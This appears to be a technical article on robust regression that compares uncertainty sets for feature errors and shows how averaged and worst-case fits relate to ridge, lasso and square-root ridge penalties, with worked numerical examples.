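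The reason is that ρ = 0.1 limits each entry's error separately in the box but limits the sum of the absolute errors in the diamond. If 10,000 absolute errors add up to at most 0.1, their average is at most 0.00001. A single entry could have an error of 0.1 only if every other entry were exactly right. Under a uniform draw, the probability that a given entry's absolute error exceeds even half of ρ is 2^(−10,000). The cap therefore makes no visible difference, because it only rules out matrices that a uniform draw would essentially never produce.

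The ellipsoidal set limits the sum of squares, which is a looser restriction on many small errors. Ten thousand entries of 0.001 have a sum of squares of 0.01, exactly the limit, although their absolute values add up to 10.

*Anti-concentration of polynomials* treats the general case. To bring the variance of every entry up to one, the unit ℓp ball has to grow by a factor proportional to N^(1/p), as *Anti-concentration of polynomials* (2026) shows. A typical entry of a ball with fixed ρ therefore shrinks like N^(−1/p): like 1/N in the diamond and 1/√N in the ellipsoidal set, and not at all in the box. Squaring this and multiplying by n shows how λ changes with the size of the data:

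- For the box, λ grows in proportion to n and does not depend on k. The eigenvalues of XᵀX also grow in proportion to n, so the shrinkage stays at 0.33% however many samples there are.
- For the ellipsoidal set, λ settles at about ρ²/k. The shrinkage falls like 1/n.
- For the diamond, λ is about 2ρ²/(nk²), which falls as samples are added. The shrinkage falls like 1/n².

Small penalties can still matter when features nearly duplicate each other. If two of the standardised features have a correlation of 0.99999, one eigenvalue is about 0.01. Along its eigenvector, the ellipsoidal penalty of 0.001 shrinks the solution by 9%, while the box penalty shrinks it by 99.7%. The diamond penalty still has no noticeable effect.

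One response is to choose ρ separately for each set. To match the box with ρ = 0.1, the ellipsoidal set needs ρ = 5.8 and the diamond needs ρ = 408. These values are larger because they limit totals over 10,000 entries. With them, all three averaged fits are identical for any data. If the analyst instead picks λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out samples, the shape of the set does not affect the averaged fit.

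Another response is to question the uniform draw. An analyst may choose the diamond because errors are rare but large, such as one mistyped value in a table, whereas a uniform draw from the diamond spreads tiny errors over every entry. Suppose the whole error ρ, with a random sign, falls on one randomly chosen entry. Every such error matrix is a tip of the same diamond. The mean square of an entry is now ρ²/N, so λ = ρ²/k = 0.001, about 5,000 times as large as for the uniform draw. The averaged fit is still ridge regression, since the errors have mean zero and never occur in two entries at once, but the assumed probabilities now affect λ far more than the boundary of the set does.

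## What penalty does each set give in the worst case?

Unlike the averaged fit, the worst-case fit uses no probabilities. For each β, it uses only the most damaging Δ in the set, so the result depends on how far the set extends in each direction. Finding that Δ turns the maximisation into a formula in r and β, which differs for each of the four sets.

### The worst perturbation lines up with the residuals

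For any Δ in the ellipsoidal set, the triangle inequality gives

‖r − Δβ‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₂ + ‖Δβ‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₂ + ρ‖β‖₂

The second step holds because each row of Δ moves its prediction by at most the length of the row times ‖β‖₂, and the squared row lengths add up to at most ρ². The two steps become equalities if Δβ points exactly opposite to r and is as long as the set permits. One matrix does both:

Δ* = −ρ (r/‖r‖₂)(β/‖β‖₂)ᵀ

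In the worst-case perturbation, the entry for sample i and feature j is proportional to rᵢβⱼ, and the squared entries sum to ρ². Multiplying the perturbation by β gives −ρ‖β‖₂ r/‖r‖₂, so every residual grows by the same factor. In the running example, with r = (1, −2, 2), β = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.1, the length of the residual vector grows from 3 to 3.5 and the squared error from 9 to 12.25. The largest change to any feature is 0.053, in the second feature of the second and third samples.

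Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove a general version. Pick any norm g to measure the residuals and any norm h to measure the coefficients, and let the set contain every Δ for which g(Δx) ≤ ρh(x) for all coefficient vectors x. Then

max over Δ of g(r − Δβ) = g(r) + ρh(β)

The upper bound again follows from the triangle inequality. To reach it, they take a vector v for which vᵀβ = h(β) and |vᵀx| ≤ h(x) for every x. The definition of the dual norm guarantees that such a v exists. They then use the matrix

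Δ = −(ρ/g(r)) r vᵀ

This gives Δβ = −ρh(β) r/g(r). The residuals become (1 + ρh(β)/g(r)) r, and their size is g(r) + ρh(β). The matrix Δ belongs to the set because g(Δx) = ρ|vᵀx| ≤ ρh(x). If r is zero, any vector of size one can replace r/g(r).

This theorem builds an uncertainty set from any given norm penalty. An analyst usually starts with a belief about the errors instead, and the set that expresses this belief may not have the form the theorem requires. The box and the diamond do not have that form when the loss is the length of the residual.

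The ellipsoidal set doesn't quite have this form either. If g and h are both ordinary length, the theorem's set contains every matrix whose largest singular value is at most ρ. The ellipsoidal set is smaller because it limits the sum of the squared singular values. The worst case is the same because Δ* belongs to both sets. All the rows of Δ* are multiples of one row, so it has a single non-zero singular value, equal to ρ. Every Schatten norm of Δ* is therefore ρ, which means Δ* belongs to every Schatten ball of size ρ. No matrix in these balls has a singular value above ρ, so they all give ‖r‖₂ + ρ‖β‖₂, as Bertsimas and Copenhaver state.

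Averaging does give these sets different penalties, because a uniform draw from a larger set tends to have larger entries. With three samples and two features, λ is 0.005 for the set that limits the largest singular value to 0.1 and 0.00375 for the ellipsoidal set.

### The largest error for each of the four sets

A perturbation Δ affects the error only through Δβ, the vector of changes in the n predictions. Suppose the set limits the ℓq norm of all the entries of Δ to at most ρ. Row i can then change prediction i by at most the row's ℓq norm times the dual norm of β, and it reaches that maximum if it is a multiple of the most damaging shift. The possible vectors Δβ are therefore exactly those whose ℓq norm is at most ρ times the dual norm of β. Finding the worst case now requires a search over n numbers instead of nk entries, in a set of the same shape.

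In the box, each prediction can move by up to ρ‖β‖₁, whatever happens to the others. The worst perturbation pushes every prediction away from its outcome by that amount, and the largest squared error is

Σᵢ(|rᵢ| + ρ‖β‖₁)²

In the ellipsoidal set, the vector of changes can have any direction and any length up to ρ‖β‖₂, which gives (‖r‖₂ + ρ‖β‖₂)² again.

In the diamond, the absolute changes add up to at most ρ‖β‖∞. The squared error is a convex function of the changes, and a convex function on a set with flat sides has its maximum at a corner. Each corner of the diamond puts the whole change m = ρ‖β‖∞ on one sample. This raises the squared error by 2m|rᵢ| + m², so the worst choice is the sample with the largest residual:

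‖r‖₂² + 2ρ‖r‖∞‖β‖∞ + ρ²‖β‖∞²

For the budget set, the maximum also lies at a corner, but the cap Γ makes the corners more complicated. At a corner, as many entries as the budget allows are at the cap, one more entry takes what is left, and the rest are zero. If Γ is at least ρ/2 but below ρ, there are two non-zero entries, of size Γ and ρ − Γ. The running example has 120 such corners. Only two of them need comparing, because the signs must make the residuals larger and the larger error belongs with the larger residual and coefficient:

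- Both errors fall on the sample with the largest residual, the larger error on the largest coefficient and the smaller one on the second largest.
- Both errors fall on the feature with the largest coefficient, the larger error in the sample with the largest residual and the smaller one in the sample with the second largest.

With errors of 0.08 and 0.02, the first option changes one prediction by 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.38 and gives a squared error of 10.66. The second changes two predictions, by 0.32 and 0.08, and gives a larger squared error, 10.71, because two samples tie for the largest residual. If the third sample's residual were 1 instead of 2, the first option would give the larger error. Lower caps spread the budget over more entries, so there are more options to compare.

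| Set | Worst perturbation | Residuals afterwards | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal | all six entries, in proportion to rᵢβⱼ | (1.17, −2.33, 2.33) | 12.25 |
| Box | all six entries at 0.1 in size | (1.7, −2.7, 2.7) | 17.47 |
| Diamond | 0.1 on the second feature of sample 2 | (1, −2.4, 2) | 10.76 |
| Budget, Γ = 0.08 | 0.08 on the second feature of sample 2, 0.02 in size on that of sample 3 | (1, −2.32, 2.08) | 10.71 |

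The cap lowers the worst-case increase in squared error by about 3%, from 1.76 to 1.71. It affects the worst case more than the average because the worst case over the diamond always lies at one of the tips that the cap cuts off.

### The term that averaging removes

The worst-case errors are much larger than the averages, which range from 9.03 to 9.25. Most of the difference comes from the cross term −2rᵀΔβ, the part of the squared error that is linear in Δ. This term averages to zero, but in the worst case it always increases the error. Its largest value is 2ρ‖r‖₂‖β‖₂ for the ellipsoidal set, 2ρ‖r‖₁‖β‖₁ for the box and 2ρ‖r‖∞‖β‖∞ for the diamond. The table splits the increase over 9 into this linear part and the quadratic part, ‖Δβ‖₂².

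| Set | Worst case, linear part | Worst case, quadratic part | Average (quadratic only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal | 3 | 0.25 | 0.094 |
| Box | 7 | 1.47 | 0.25 |
| Diamond | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.027 |
| Budget, Γ = 0.08 | 1.6 | 0.11 | 0.027 |

The ratio of the worst-case increase to the averaged increase grows as the errors become smaller. For the ellipsoidal set, it is about 35 at ρ = 0.1 and about 320 at ρ = 0.01, because the tenfold drop in ρ makes the linear part of the worst-case increase ten times smaller but the averaged increase a hundred times smaller.

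The linear part also makes the penalty depend on how well the model fits. The ridge penalty on a given β is λ‖β‖₂² whatever the residuals, but the worst-case penalty on the same β grows with the residuals because r multiplies ‖β‖₂ in the linear part. If a model fits the data perfectly, r and the linear part are both zero, and the worst-case squared error over the ellipsoidal set is just the ridge penalty ρ²‖β‖₂².

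The worst-case and averaged fits can differ considerably. In the earlier example with 1000 samples, ten standardised and uncorrelated features and ρ = 0.1, suppose that all ten true coefficients are 1 and that the features and outcome noise are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. For the box, the worst-case fit shrinks each coefficient by about 10% and the averaged fit by 0.33%. For the ellipsoidal set, the worst-case fit shrinks each coefficient by about 0.1%, which is a thousand times as much as the averaged fit but still too little to notice.

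### A separate budget for each sample

The budget set above has a single limit for the whole table. The idea of a budget comes from linear optimisation, where each constraint has its own uncertain coefficients. Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, were concerned that robust solutions could be too conservative, so they gave each constraint an adjustable budget for the number of its coefficients that can be at their limits at once. In regression, each sample corresponds to a constraint.

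Suppose, then, that in each row of Δ no entry exceeds Γ in size and the absolute values add up to at most mΓ. If m is a whole number, the most damaging shift puts an error of size Γ on each of the m features with the largest coefficients. The prediction changes by Γ times S, where S is the sum of the m largest absolute coefficients. (If m is 1.25, say, S is the largest one plus a quarter of the next.) The rows do not share a budget, so every sample suffers its own worst shift, and the largest squared error is

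Σᵢ(|rᵢ| + ΓS)²

As m goes from 1 to k, S goes from ‖β‖∞ to ‖β‖₁. At m = k, the formula is the same as the one for the box.

In the running example, giving each sample the limits that previously applied to the whole table (Γ = 0.08 and a sum of 0.1) means that m = 1.25. Each prediction can move by up to 0.08 × (4 + 0.25 × 3) = 0.38, and the largest squared error is 13.23 instead of 10.71. The difference grows with the size of the dataset because a separate budget allows errors in every record, while a shared budget is split among all of them. A separate budget is the more natural description of a table in which each record may have one or two wrong fields.

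### Limits on whole columns, and the lasso

The set that limits the length of each column of Δ leads to the lasso, which minimises the squared error plus a multiple of ‖β‖₁. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proposed this set for features that come out of a noisy processing step whose error has a known bound. Let δⱼ be column j of Δ, with length at most cⱼ. The triangle inequality gives

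‖r − Σⱼβⱼδⱼ‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₂ + Σⱼcⱼ|βⱼ|

The perturbations δⱼ = −cⱼ sign(βⱼ) u reach the bound, where u is the unit vector r/‖r‖₂ (or any unit vector if r is zero). Column j then adds cⱼ|βⱼ|u to the residuals. These vectors and r all point along u, so their lengths add and the worst-case error equals ‖r‖₂ + Σⱼcⱼ|βⱼ|.

If every cⱼ is 0.1, the worst-case residual length in the running example is 3 + 0.7 = 3.7, so the worst-case squared error is 13.69. The loss here is the residual length, not its square, but Xu and colleagues note that the two versions of the lasso agree if the penalty strength is adjusted. If another norm measures both the residuals and the columns, the same proof works and the penalty is still a weighted ℓ1 norm.

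The set helps explain why the lasso gives some features a coefficient of exactly zero. Xu and colleagues prove in the conference version of their paper that a feature gets no weight if it is nearly orthogonal to the outcome and to the features in use. The feature's column is the sum of a part in the span of the outcome and those other features and a part orthogonal to all of them. If the first part is no longer than c, the set contains a perturbation that removes it. The remaining part cannot reduce the residual, so leaving the feature out is optimal in the worst case. In the extreme case, the whole column is shorter than c and a perturbation can erase it completely.

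Where the probability distribution of the errors is known, Xu and colleagues suggest setting each limit cⱼ so that the length of the error in column j exceeds it only with a chosen small probability. Suppose the errors in a table of 1000 samples are independent and uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. A column of errors has a length of about 1.83 and is longer than 1.9 only about 0.2% of the time. If c = 1.9 and the features are standardised, so that their columns have length 31.6, the lasso drops any feature whose correlation with every linear combination of the outcome and the features in use is below 0.06. A box that contains the same errors has to allow error columns of length 3.16, because all 1000 errors could be at their limit together.

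Xu and colleagues also consider joint limits on the columns. Write down the k column lengths and limit some symmetric norm of that list to ρ. The penalty is then ρ times the dual norm of β. With ρ = 0.1 in the running example, this gives three exact penalties:

| Limit on the column lengths | Worst-case residual length | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Each at most 0.1 | ‖r‖₂ + 0.1‖β‖₁ = 3.7 | 13.69 |
| Root sum of squares at most 0.1 (ellipsoidal) | ‖r‖₂ + 0.1‖β‖₂ = 3.5 | 12.25 |
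| Sum at most 0.1 | ‖r‖₂ + 0.1‖β‖∞ = 3.4 | 11.56 |

Another set allows errors in at most m features, without specifying which ones. If the error in each affected column has length at most c, the penalty is c times the sum of the m largest absolute coefficients. This applies Bertsimas and Sim's idea to columns, and here the worst case does equal the residual length plus a penalty.

These sets are exact because they limit only the length of a column, not its direction, so the worst columns can align with any r. The box and the diamond restrict each sample's entry separately, so they allow longer columns in some directions than in others.

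Adding perturbations from two sets adds their penalties, as long as both can line up with r. The elastic net, which uses both an ℓ1 and an ℓ2 penalty, is the worst case over a sum of two perturbations, one with a limit on the size of each column and one from the ellipsoidal set. Bertsimas and Copenhaver's own results show that the box does not give an exact ℓ1 penalty, so they cannot be right to describe the first perturbation as coming from the box.

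### How far the box and the diamond are from a penalty

Every matrix whose columns have length at most ρ lies in the box, since no entry can be larger than its column's length. Every matrix in the box has columns of length at most √n ρ. The worst case over the box therefore lies between two lasso objectives:

‖r‖₂ + ρ‖β‖₁ ≤ worst case over the box ≤ ‖r‖₂ + √n ρ‖β‖₁

In the running example, the bounds are 3.70 and 4.21, and the true value is √17.47 = 4.18. With 1000 samples, the upper penalty is about 32 times the lower one, so the bounds alone give little information about the penalty's strength.

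Where the penalty falls between the bounds depends on the residuals. When they are large compared with the changes in the predictions, the worst-case length exceeds ‖r‖₂ by about ρ‖β‖₁ times the ratio ‖r‖₁/‖r‖₂. Bertsimas and Copenhaver derive this approximation to show that no better lower bound exists. The ratio is 1 when one sample has all the residual and √n when all residuals have the same size. For normally distributed residuals it is about 0.8√n, so the box usually behaves like a lasso with a penalty near the upper end. But the ratio changes with β, so no fixed penalty strength reproduces the box penalty.

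For the diamond, the bounds are ‖r‖₂ + (ρ/√n)‖β‖∞ and ‖r‖₂ + ρ‖β‖∞. In the running example they are 3.23 and 3.40, and the true value is 3.28. The corresponding ratio is ‖r‖∞/‖r‖₂, which is largest when one sample has the entire residual. In that case, the diamond's true value is close to its upper bound, while the box's is close to its lower bound.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver characterise exactly when the worst case reaches its upper bound, the loss plus a penalty. Let the loss be the ℓp norm of the residuals, let the set limit the ℓq norm of all the entries of Δ, and let there be at least two samples. The worst case then equals the upper bound for every r and β if and only if p is 1, q or ∞. For any other p, it is below the bound for almost every r. This is because the triangle inequality is then an equality only if Δβ and r point in the same direction (up to sign), and when p and q differ,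 the largest possible Δβ points in only finitely many directions. When the loss is the residual length, these directions change all the predictions by the same absolute amount for the box, and change only one prediction for the diamond.

With the usual residual length (p = 2), the ellipsoidal set is the only one of this kind that gives an exact penalty. An analyst who wants to protect against errors in the box set can still get an exact penalty by changing the loss to p = 1 or p = ∞. If the loss is the sum of absolute residuals (p = 1), a change of 0.7 in a prediction adds 0.7 to the loss however large the residual already is. The worst case over the box is therefore exactly ‖r‖₁ + nρ‖β‖₁, or 5 + 2.1 = 7.1 in the running example. For the diamond it is ‖r‖₁ + ρ‖β‖∞ = 5.4. The cap in the budget set makes no difference to this loss, because errors of 0.08 and 0.02 on the same feature in two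 samples add as much as a single error of 0.1. If the loss is the largest absolute residual (p = ∞), only the perturbation to one sample matters.

The gap between the worst case and its bounds matters because, as Bertsimas and Copenhaver state, minimising one need not give the same coefficients as minimising the other. Their further claim that the path of worst-case fits (as ρ varies) and the path of penalised fits may have no point in common is too strong, because both paths reach β = 0. Once the set is large enough to contain −X, the perturbation can cancel X and leave an error of ‖y‖₂ whatever β is. The error at β = 0 is always ‖y‖₂, so β = 0 is a worst-case fit. Adding a strong enough penalty to the residual length also gives β = 0.

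Their example also contains a mistake. It has one feature with values 2, 1 and 0, outcomes that are all 1, and a diamond set. They conclude that the worst-case coefficient is 0.6 for every ρ, but at ρ = 1 a coefficient of 1/3 has a largest squared error of 2.33, compared with 2.76 for 0.6. The coefficient 1/3 is also on the penalised path, because with one feature the worst-case and penalised paths cover the same interval between the least-squares coefficient and zero.

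Even with two features, the worst-case fit over the diamond can differ from every least-squares fit penalized by ‖β‖∞. Take three samples with features (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) and outcomes 5, −1 and −1. Least squares gives β = (3, 1), with residuals 1, −2 and 1. Because the columns are orthogonal, a growing penalty on ‖β‖∞ first shrinks β₁ from 3 to 1 while β₂ stays at 1, and then shrinks both together to zero. The worst-case fit over the diamond with ρ = 0.1 is about (2.89, 0.90), so β₂ falls below 1 while β₁ is still larger. The worst perturbation in the diamond always falls on the sample with the largest residual, and lowering β₂ reduces the size of that residual from 2 to 1.90.

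## When does the worst-case fit coincide with a ridge fit?

For the ellipsoidal set, the worst-case fit minimises the square-root ridge objective, ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + ρ‖β‖₂. The minimising β is always a ridge fit for some λ, if λ = 0 and infinite λ count as limiting cases, but this λ depends on the data as well as on ρ.

### The λ that matches a given ρ

The result goes back to *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data* (El Ghaoui and Lebret, 1997), which minimises the worst-case residual and presents the method as a rigorous way to compute a ridge-type penalty. *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties* (Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues, 1997) independently solves a closely related problem in which the largest singular value of Δ is limited, which gives the same penalty.

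If r and β are both non-zero, the objective has a gradient, and setting it to zero gives

−Xᵀr/‖r‖₂ + ρβ/‖β‖₂ = 0

Multiplying by ‖r‖₂ and writing out r = y − Xβ turns this into the ridge equations:

(XᵀX + λI)β = Xᵀy, with λ = ρ‖r‖₂/‖β‖₂

The objective is convex, so any β that solves these equations is a minimiser. But λ depends on the fitted r and β, so an analyst who chooses ρ learns λ only after fitting.

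Squaring the whole worst-case error leaves the minimiser unchanged, as Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, also note. The squared form is

(‖r‖₂ + ρ‖β‖₂)² = ‖r‖₂² + 2ρ‖r‖₂‖β‖₂ + ρ²‖β‖₂²

The first and last terms form a ridge objective with λ = ρ², but the middle term also depends on β, so the matching λ generally differs from ρ². It is smaller than ρ² when ‖r‖₂ < ρ‖β‖₂ and larger when ‖r‖₂ > ρ‖β‖₂.

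Chandrasekaran and colleagues also consider errors in only some of the columns. The worst-case penalty is then ρ times the length of the coefficient vector for those columns, and the matching ridge fit penalises only those coefficients. This applies naturally to models with an intercept, because the column of ones contains no errors.

### Three data points

With one feature x = (1, 2, 2), outcomes y = (1, 2, 3) and no intercept, xᵀx = 9 and xᵀy = 11. Least squares therefore gives a coefficient of 11/9, or about 1.222, and ridge regression gives 11/(9 + λ).

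With ρ = 2, the worst-case coefficient is 1. The residuals are (0, 0, 1), so ‖r‖₂ = 1 and λ = 2 × 1/1 = 2. Ridge regression with λ = 2 gives the same coefficient, 11/11 = 1. The worst-case residual length is 1 + 2 = 3.

For other values of ρ, the gradient condition is 11 − 9β = ρ‖r‖₂. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in β, and the root below 11/9 is

β = [11 − ρ√(5/(9 − ρ²))]/9

This reaches zero at ρ = 11/√14 ≈ 2.94, and the coefficient is exactly zero for every larger ρ. The table's last two columns show the averaged fit over the same set, for which λ = 3ρ²/5.

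| ρ | Worst-case coefficient | Matching λ | Averaged coefficient | Averaged λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.214 | 0.061 | 1.221 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 1.134 | 0.70 | 1.146 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.965 | 2.4 |
| 2.9 | 0.284 | 29.7 | 0.783 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0 | none | 0.764 | 5.4 |

For small ρ, the matching λ grows in proportion to ρ and the averaged λ in proportion to ρ², so the worst-case fit shrinks the coefficient more. At ρ = 2 it shrinks the coefficient less, because the model fits these three points closely and the small residual keeps the matching λ small. As ρ nears 2.94, the worst-case fit again shrinks the coefficient more, and the matching λ grows without limit.

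### Errors in the outcomes as well

El Ghaoui and Lebret allowed errors in y too. Let δ be the vector of errors in the outcomes, and let a single limit ρ apply to the root sum of squares of all the entries of Δ and δ together. The perturbed residuals are r − Δβ + δ. This is r minus the enlarged error matrix [Δ δ] times the vector (β, −1), which has length √(‖β‖₂² + 1). The earlier argument therefore applies unchanged, and the worst-case residual length is

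‖r‖₂ + ρ√(1 + ‖β‖₂²)

The 2010 survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* states the result in this form. Setting the gradient to zero again gives the ridge equations, now with λ = ρ‖r‖₂/√(1 + ‖β‖₂²).

For the same ρ, this version shrinks the coefficients less, although it allows for more kinds of error. The worst perturbation must divide a fixed total between X and y, and no choice of β can reduce the error from the part added to y. In the three-point example with ρ = 2, the coefficient is about 1.083 instead of 1, and λ is about 1.16 instead of 2.

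The two fits differ more at large ρ. At ρ = 3, where errors in x alone already give a coefficient of zero, the joint version gives about 0.98, and even at ρ = 30 it gives about 0.1. The new penalty is flat at β = 0, like the ridge penalty, so it barely increases when β moves slightly away from zero, and the fit is never exactly zero unless Xᵀy = 0.

Separate limits on the two kinds of error have a simpler effect. If the length of δ can be at most η regardless of the error in X, Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that the worst case is ‖r‖₂ + ρ‖β‖₂ + η. The constant η raises the guaranteed error but does not change the coefficients.

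### The two ends of the path

With errors in X alone, the fit is exactly zero if and only if

ρ ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖₂/‖y‖₂

Starting from β = 0, a small step of length s shortens the residual vector by at most about s‖Xᵀy‖₂/‖y‖₂ and adds ρs to the penalty. Once ρ reaches ‖Xᵀy‖₂/‖y‖₂, no step lowers the objective, so the worst-case fit is zero. In ridge regression, a step of length s along Xᵀy adds only λs² to the penalty, which for small enough s is less than the drop in squared error, however large λ is. Ridge regression therefore gives a zero fit at a finite λ only if Xᵀy = 0.

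The threshold is also the size of the smallest perturbation that makes every feature useless. The matrix Δ = −y(yᵀX)/‖y‖₂² has this size and makes every column of X + Δ orthogonal to y, so no β can bring the error below ‖y‖₂, the error at β = 0. In the example, it turns x = (1, 2, 2) into about (0.21, 0.43, −0.36). This is a perturbation of size 2.94 to a column of length 3, so ρ = 2 already corresponds to very bad data.

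At the other end of the path, the fit may pass through all the data. Suppose n ≤ k and the rows of X are independent, so that some coefficients reproduce y exactly. The shortest such β is Xᵀα, where α = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. This is also the limit of the ridge fits as λ goes to zero. It is the worst-case fit for every positive ρ up to

‖Xᵀα‖₂/‖α‖₂

To see why, suppose the residual vector has small length s instead of zero. The required length of β then falls by at most about s‖α‖₂/‖Xᵀα‖₂. Below the threshold, ρ times this reduction is less than s, the increase in the residual's length.

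For example, let the rows of X be (1, 0) and (0, 2) and let y = (1, 2). The coefficients (1, 1) fit exactly, and α = (1, 0.5). The thresholds are 1.265 and 1.844. The worst-case fit is (1, 1) for ρ up to 1.265, a ridge fit with positive λ for ρ between the thresholds, and zero for ρ of 1.844 or more. For positive λ, ridge regression gives (1/(1 + λ), 4/(4 + λ)), which never equals (1, 1) or zero.

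An exact fit is also possible with more samples than features if y is an exact linear combination of the columns. In that case, Chandrasekaran and colleagues find the same sequence of exact fit, ridge fit and zero fit. With ordinary noisy data and n > k, no β fits exactly, so only the upper threshold remains.

The two thresholds can coincide, as when X is the identity matrix and both are 1. For β = ty with t between 0 and 1, the objective is (1 − t)‖y‖₂ + ρt‖y‖₂, which is linear in t, so it has a minimum at an endpoint. The fit is y for ρ < 1 and zero for ρ > 1. At ρ = 1, every point on the segment between them is a minimiser.

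Robust regression that limits the error in each row separately has similar end points, though its fits in between need not be ridge fits. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that if each row's error has length at most δ, the fit is zero once δ reaches ‖Xᵀy‖₂ divided by the sum of the absolute outcomes. If the rows are independent, the fit passes through all the data for δ up to ‖Xᵀα‖₂/(n‖α‖∞). On simulated data with 60 samples and 200 features, the training error dropped abruptly to zero at this predicted lower threshold, while the training error of ridge regression approached zero gradually. In their earlier paper, on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, all the coefficients collapsed to zero at a δ of about 0.3, while the ridge coefficients decayed slowly.

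### What "equivalent" means here

Bertsimas and Copenhaver concede in a footnote that, strictly speaking, they recover problems equivalent to ridge regression and the lasso, not those methods themselves. For ridge regression, the two problems are equivalent in the following sense. Every worst-case fit over the ellipsoidal set is a ridge fit or one of its two limits. Conversely, every ridge fit with λ > 0 and non-zero r and β is a worst-case fit, for

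ρ = λ‖β‖₂/‖r‖₂

The two methods therefore give the same collection of fits, but the λ that matches a given ρ depends on the data. In the three-point example with x = (1, 2, 2) and ρ = 1, reordering the outcomes to (3, 2, 1) puts the points further from the best-fitting line through the origin. The worst-case coefficient is then 0.736, and the matching λ rises from 0.70 to 3.2. If the outcomes equal x, the fit is exact, the coefficient is 1 and λ is zero.

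Cross-validating over λ can give a different final fit from cross-validating over ρ, even though either procedure could have produced the other's fit. Each candidate λ stays the same across subsets of the data, whereas each candidate ρ corresponds to a different λ on each subset, larger where the model fits badly.

The singular values of X show how the labels are spaced. Let dᵢ be a singular value and cᵢ the component of y along the matching direction in the space of outcomes. For directions that the features cannot reach, set dᵢ = 0. Substituting the ridge formula into the expression for ρ gives

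ρ² = Σ wᵢdᵢ² / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = cᵢ²/(dᵢ² + λ)²

ρ² is a weighted average of the squared singular values. As λ grows, the weight shifts towards the larger ones, so ρ rises or stays the same. If X is the identity, every dᵢ is 1, so ρ = 1 along the whole ridge path.

Nearly the same thing happens whenever the singular values are nearly equal, as they are for random data with many more features than samples. With 10 samples and 10,000 independent standard normal features, they lie roughly between 97 and 103. All the ridge fits, from nearly exact to nearly zero, then correspond to values of ρ in that narrow range, so a grid such as ρ = 50, 100, 150 would mostly return the two extremes.

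*Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar jump for the unsquared loss with an ℓ1 penalty, assuming noiseless data, far more features than samples and a particular number of non-zero true coefficients. The fit recovers the true coefficients just below a critical penalty strength, but just above it predicts no better than a model with all coefficients set to zero.

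With many more samples than features, the relation between λ and ρ is smoother. In the earlier example, with 1000 samples and ten features, ‖r‖₂ is about 31.6 and ‖β‖₂ about 3.16, so λ is about 10ρ for weak penalties. Averaging over the box with entries of up to 0.1 gave a ridge fit with λ = 3.3, which is also the worst-case fit over an ellipsoidal set with ρ of about 0.33. This set is small compared with the box, where a typical error matrix has a root sum of squares of 5.8.

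The worst-case and averaged fits under the ellipsoidal set are both ridge fits, but they differ widely when the penalty is strong. The worst-case fit is zero once ρ reaches about 30, while the averaged fit at ρ = 30 has λ = 90 and shrinks the coefficients by only 8%.

### Computing the fit

Since λ and the fit depend on each other, Chandrasekaran and colleagues substitute the ridge formula for β into λ = ρ‖r‖₂/‖β‖₂. The resulting equation, which they call the secular equation, has λ as its only unknown and at most one positive root. Once they have computed a singular value decomposition of X, evaluating the equation for any λ takes only a few sums. They then find λ by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain the root. The thresholds must be checked first, because outside them there is no positive root.

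Bisection needs an upper limit on λ, and there is no obvious choice. In *Iterative Solutions of Min-Max Parameter Estimation with Bounded Data Uncertainties*, Sayed, Garulli and Chandrasekaran avoid this by guessing λ, computing the ridge fit, taking ρ‖r‖₂/‖β‖₂ as the next guess, and repeating. They prove that this converges from any positive starting value when y is not an exact combination of the columns and ρ is below the upper threshold. A larger guess gives a larger next guess, so the sequence rises to the root from below or falls to it from above.

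In the three-point example with ρ = 2, starting from λ = 1 gives 1.51, 1.74 and 1.86, converging to 2. Each step removes about half of the remaining error. Sayed and colleagues found in simulations that convergence slows when ρ is close to the upper threshold. The same happens in this example at ρ = 2.9, where each step near the root removes only about 1.5% of the error.

El Ghaoui and Lebret instead solve the problem directly as a second-order cone program, a convex problem that general solvers handle efficiently. The program minimises t + ρs subject to ‖y − Xβ‖₂ ≤ t and ‖β‖₂ ≤ s, and solving it takes about as much computation as one singular value decomposition. It does not use λ, so the zero fit and the exact fit need no special treatment. Anyone who already has a ridge path can skip both methods, compute λ‖β‖₂/‖r‖₂ for each fit on it, and pick the fit whose value is closest to the desired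 ρ.

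## Can a worst-case problem give exactly the ridge objective?

A worst-case problem gives exactly the ridge objective if the adversary who chooses the errors can spread each sample out but cannot shift its average position. Without that restriction, the worst case over the ellipsoidal set is square-root ridge, and the ridge λ that gives the same solution depends on the data. The restriction comes from distributionally robust optimisation, in which the adversary changes the distribution of the data instead of adding one fixed table of errors.

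### Moving the data at a limited cost

The n samples define a distribution that puts probability 1/n on each of them. An adversary can turn this into another distribution by moving each sample's probability to one point or splitting it among several. Each way of doing so moves the probability some squared distance on average. The Wasserstein distance of order 2 between two distributions is the square root of the smallest such average over all ways of turning one into the other.

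Suppose the adversary can spend at most δ, so that δ is the largest allowed mean squared movement. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, let only the features move, by giving any change in an outcome an infinite cost. Writing MSE for the mean squared error ‖r‖₂²/n, they show that the largest mean squared error the adversary can cause is

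(√MSE + √δ‖β‖₂)²

The proof is the same as for the ellipsoidal set, with root mean squares in place of lengths. Let eᵢ be the vector by which the adversary moves sample i, which is random if the adversary splits the sample. The residual becomes rᵢ − eᵢᵀβ. The root mean square of eᵢᵀβ is at most √δ‖β‖₂, so the new root mean squared error is at most √MSE + √δ‖β‖₂.

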